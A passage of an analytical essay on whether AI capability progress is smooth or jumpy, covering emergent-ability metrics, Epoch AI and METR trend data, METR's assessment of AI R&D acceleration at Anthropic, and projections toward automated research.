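Accuracy rises by the same amount from row to row, but success goes from about 1 per cent to 36. Suppose the four rows are models released a year apart. An analyst who extrapolated success from the first three would expect a gain of 5.5 points in the last year. The actual gain was almost 24 points, which would have taken 4.3 years at that rate, so the last model would seem to have arrived 3.3 years early. An analyst who extrapolated accuracy per step instead would have predicted the gain exactly.

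Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a jump in a test score is poor evidence of a jump inside the model. Their argument is less reassuring about the practical effects of a jump, because all-or-nothing scoring is often closer to what users need. A customer wants the whole sum to be right, and a program with one wrong character may not run. A smooth measure also helps forecasters only if they choose it in advance and know what level it must reach.

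Some thresholds remain when the measure changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that models stayed at chance on several tests until their loss fell below a certain value, and that this effect persisted under continuous measures. Researchers can also see the internal change behind one sharp rise, the formation of induction heads early in training. Smooth loss makes a simultaneous leap across all skills unlikely, but it does not rule out a leap in a particular skill.

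### Two faster trends

For most of the period since 2023, the best public models have advanced along fairly straight lines on Epoch AI's index. Models without step-by-step reasoning gained about 6 points a year. Since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the record has risen 14 points a year. None of the thirteen reasoning models that set a record was more than about six weeks ahead of the fitted line, though Epoch AI fitted the line to those same thirteen models, which makes the fit look a little better than it otherwise would.

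Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the change in 2024 was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and testing how well each predicted the following months. Progress had clearly sped up on three of four measures, and the best description overall was two straight lines with a one-off jump between them. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On some measures, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the data do not yet show whether the rate of progress changed once or is still increasing.

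The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that AI companies have not trained for much. Only about a year of data came from before the reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

METR's time horizons have more intuitive units. A model's horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He noted that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, but no very large jump had followed.

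A later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, found growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It projected that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of compute spending. Companies can expand a small part of their budget much faster than the whole, but only until that part becomes large.

However, some tenfold increases in time horizon are much easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. For a model, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If a model improved at a steady pace, its time horizon would grow quickly through the easier range and then more slowly. Leading models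 crossed most of that range in 2023 and 2024, so this effect probably does not explain the faster growth since then.

All these measures favour tasks whose answers a program can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential growth continued for some abilities, but models did worse where the work needed judgment. The models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful.

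The gap is also large in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None reached the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two at the top of its index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those AI companies measured in their own research. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam finds that this gap is growing.

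The smooth trends describe well-specified tasks. Research ability might rise more slowly, or it might stay low until models acquire some missing kind of judgment and then catch up quickly. Naam's figures are evidence for slower growth so far.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Public models provide little evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development, because companies keep their newest systems and most of their research data private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR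 took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of models, mostly for data analysis.

The staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out. But they did see benchmark scores for unreleased models, and this made their main calculation possible. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, called AECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since:

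| Estimate | New rate as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| AECI, central estimate | 1.9 |
| AECI, 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2 |

A multiple of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. METR says it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

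METR offers two explanations for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4, which matters for the argument about recursion. AECI may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 would be too low.

Catching up probably explains part of it too. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic's best model was 3.4 points behind the record in early October 2025. Eight months later, its Claude Fable 5 set a new record, 0.8 points above the old one. Anthropic's best score rose by about 15.5 points in that time, and about 4 of those points came from closing the gap and taking the lead. A company that is behind can learn from its rivals, so it can progress faster than it would if it were leading.

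METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9-fold, the estimate implies that it would have sped up about 1.2-fold without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks that other factors helped to start it in late 2025.

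Outsiders cannot check most of the study's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact unpublished information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that it relied on redacted evidence and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The study therefore deserves more weight than a company's own statement, but less than a published analysis that others could repeat.

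In August, Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, in a statement whose redactions were disputed. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97, just under that limit, from one of the main indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

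### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
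2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. After several months at the new pace, the figure may have to be about ten.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. The agreement between this figure and Cotra's estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and Cotra's second step assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. If the elasticity is well below 1, even unlimited labour might not double the pace. In July, Kwa (2026) had inferred from the growth in Anthropic's merged code only that the gain was more than twofold.

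A controlled experiment gives a smaller but more reliable number. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, released four months later. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Fable 5 scores 7.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index, so each point corresponds to a speed-up of about 8 per cent, compounded. This is close to the 9 per cent derived from engineers' own reports, which was used to estimate the strength of the research loop at 0.6. However, the experiment covered only one well-specified task, and participants did not have to choose what to work on.

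### Apparent jumps, in years of progress

Several recent events have looked like jumps. AI Impacts' measure, which counts how many years early the progress came, gives a way to compare them:

| Event | What happened | How early |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 6.6 points above the previous record on Epoch AI's index, after 12 weeks | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | About six months of progress on AECI in two | About 4 months |
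| Anthropic's models, October 2025 to October 2026 | Nearly two years of progress on AECI in one | About 11 months, spread over a year |
| ARC-AGI-3, March to November 2026 | From under 1 per cent to 79 per cent | No earlier trend |

None of the first three comes close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. A company progressing at 1.9 times the old rate would need about eleven years to get ten years ahead of the old trend. The reasoning models would not have met even a one-year threshold.

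By June 2026, the record was almost 19 points above the old trend, or nearly three years ahead of it. About ten months of that lead came from the initial jump when reasoning models arrived, and the rest came from their faster rate of improvement afterward.

Mythos is harder to interpret. Todd considers four explanations for its lead on AECI:

- It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up.
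- Anthropic could have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost customers about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large.
- Models could be acquiring general skills for long tasks, in which case progress on such tasks would keep accelerating.
- AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress tripled.

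He finds the first two most plausible. He also notes that an outside estimate put Mythos on the trend line of Epoch AI's index, though the estimate was converted from AECI scores. Later models should improve at the old pace from a higher level if a single unusually large training run caused the step, and at a faster pace if AI research caused it.

The later data suggest both a jump and a faster rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone would fit a single step at Mythos with no change of rate, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's study rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. However, it is easy to fit both a jump and a new slope to so few models,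 and a 1.9-fold change of rate without a jump remains possible. Progress has become faster in either case.

The unreleased models were only slightly ahead of the public ones of the same date. In two cases, dprkay estimated the difference at 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. One of these models was an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

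The most dramatic gains were on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places an AI in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored below 1 per cent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the same set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

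AI Impacts' method can't be used here because the test was new in March and had no trend to extrapolate. The percentages also exaggerate how uneven the climb was. Epoch AI's index models the chance of answering a question correctly as an S-shaped curve that rises with ability, so answers on a test with questions of similar difficulty can go from nearly all wrong to mostly right over a narrow range of ability. If a model's odds of success had slightly more than doubled every month from March, its monthly scores would have been about 1, 2, 4, 9, 16, 29, 46, 64 and 79 per cent. After three months most people would have called the test unsolved, though the odds would already have risen about ninefold.

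The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores came from the surrounding software, not a better model. An analyst who compared March's standard result with November's adapted one would mistake that difference for progress in models. OpenAI also released several models between March and November, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so scores could have risen in several steps.

For anyone who needed to prepare for AI that can learn unfamiliar rules by exploring, eight months was still very little time.

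### A record made mostly by people

People did nearly all the work of building successor models for most of the period in these graphs. Even in spring 2026, Todd thought that AI had probably multiplied the productivity of Anthropic's researchers by only about 1.6, and the overall rate of progress by about 1.2. The smooth trend therefore mainly reflects human research at companies that kept adding people and chips.

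The track record is also short. Since GPT-4, seventeen models have set a new high on Epoch AI's index, and none was a full year early. If each new high had a 16 per cent chance of being that early, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of the seventeen would be. So even if AI had built all seventeen models, this track record could not rule out a substantial chance that the next will be a surprise.

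Whether the smoothness lasts depends on what caused it. If it came from computing power, which companies can add only as fast as they get chips, it should continue after research is automated. But in December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute Claude models took to train. Mythos may be an exception, so a larger training run could still explain its lead. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments.

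On this account, the trends stayed smooth even though they came mainly from ideas, which could arrive in bursts. One reason is that thousands of people were finding small improvements at the same time. Another may be that the advantage of the most valuable ideas, such as the transformer, grew gradually as companies trained larger models. Both could remain true if research is automated.

Competition is a less dependable source of smoothness. Publicly observed capability rises in small steps partly because several companies are within weeks of each other and release models often. If AI research gave one company a lasting lead, or if companies withheld their best models for longer, the public would see larger steps. METR's study is useful here because it includes models the public had not seen.

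It also covers the first period in which AI may have contributed a large share of the research, and it shows faster progress without a very large jump. But one year is too short to show whether the rate will keep rising. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within another year. If the rate has doubled only once, progress would look almost the same at first. Starting from 29 points a year, AECI would rise by 14.5 points in six months if the rate stayed constant, and by 17.3 if the rate kept doubling every year. The best models on Epoch AI's index have scored up to 1.7 points above their trend, so one or two new releases might not distinguish the two paths for several months. After a full year the gains would be 29 and 42 points, and the difference would be obvious. On the faster path, Anthropic would make as much progress in that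 year as it would have made in 2.7 years at its pre-October 2025 rate.
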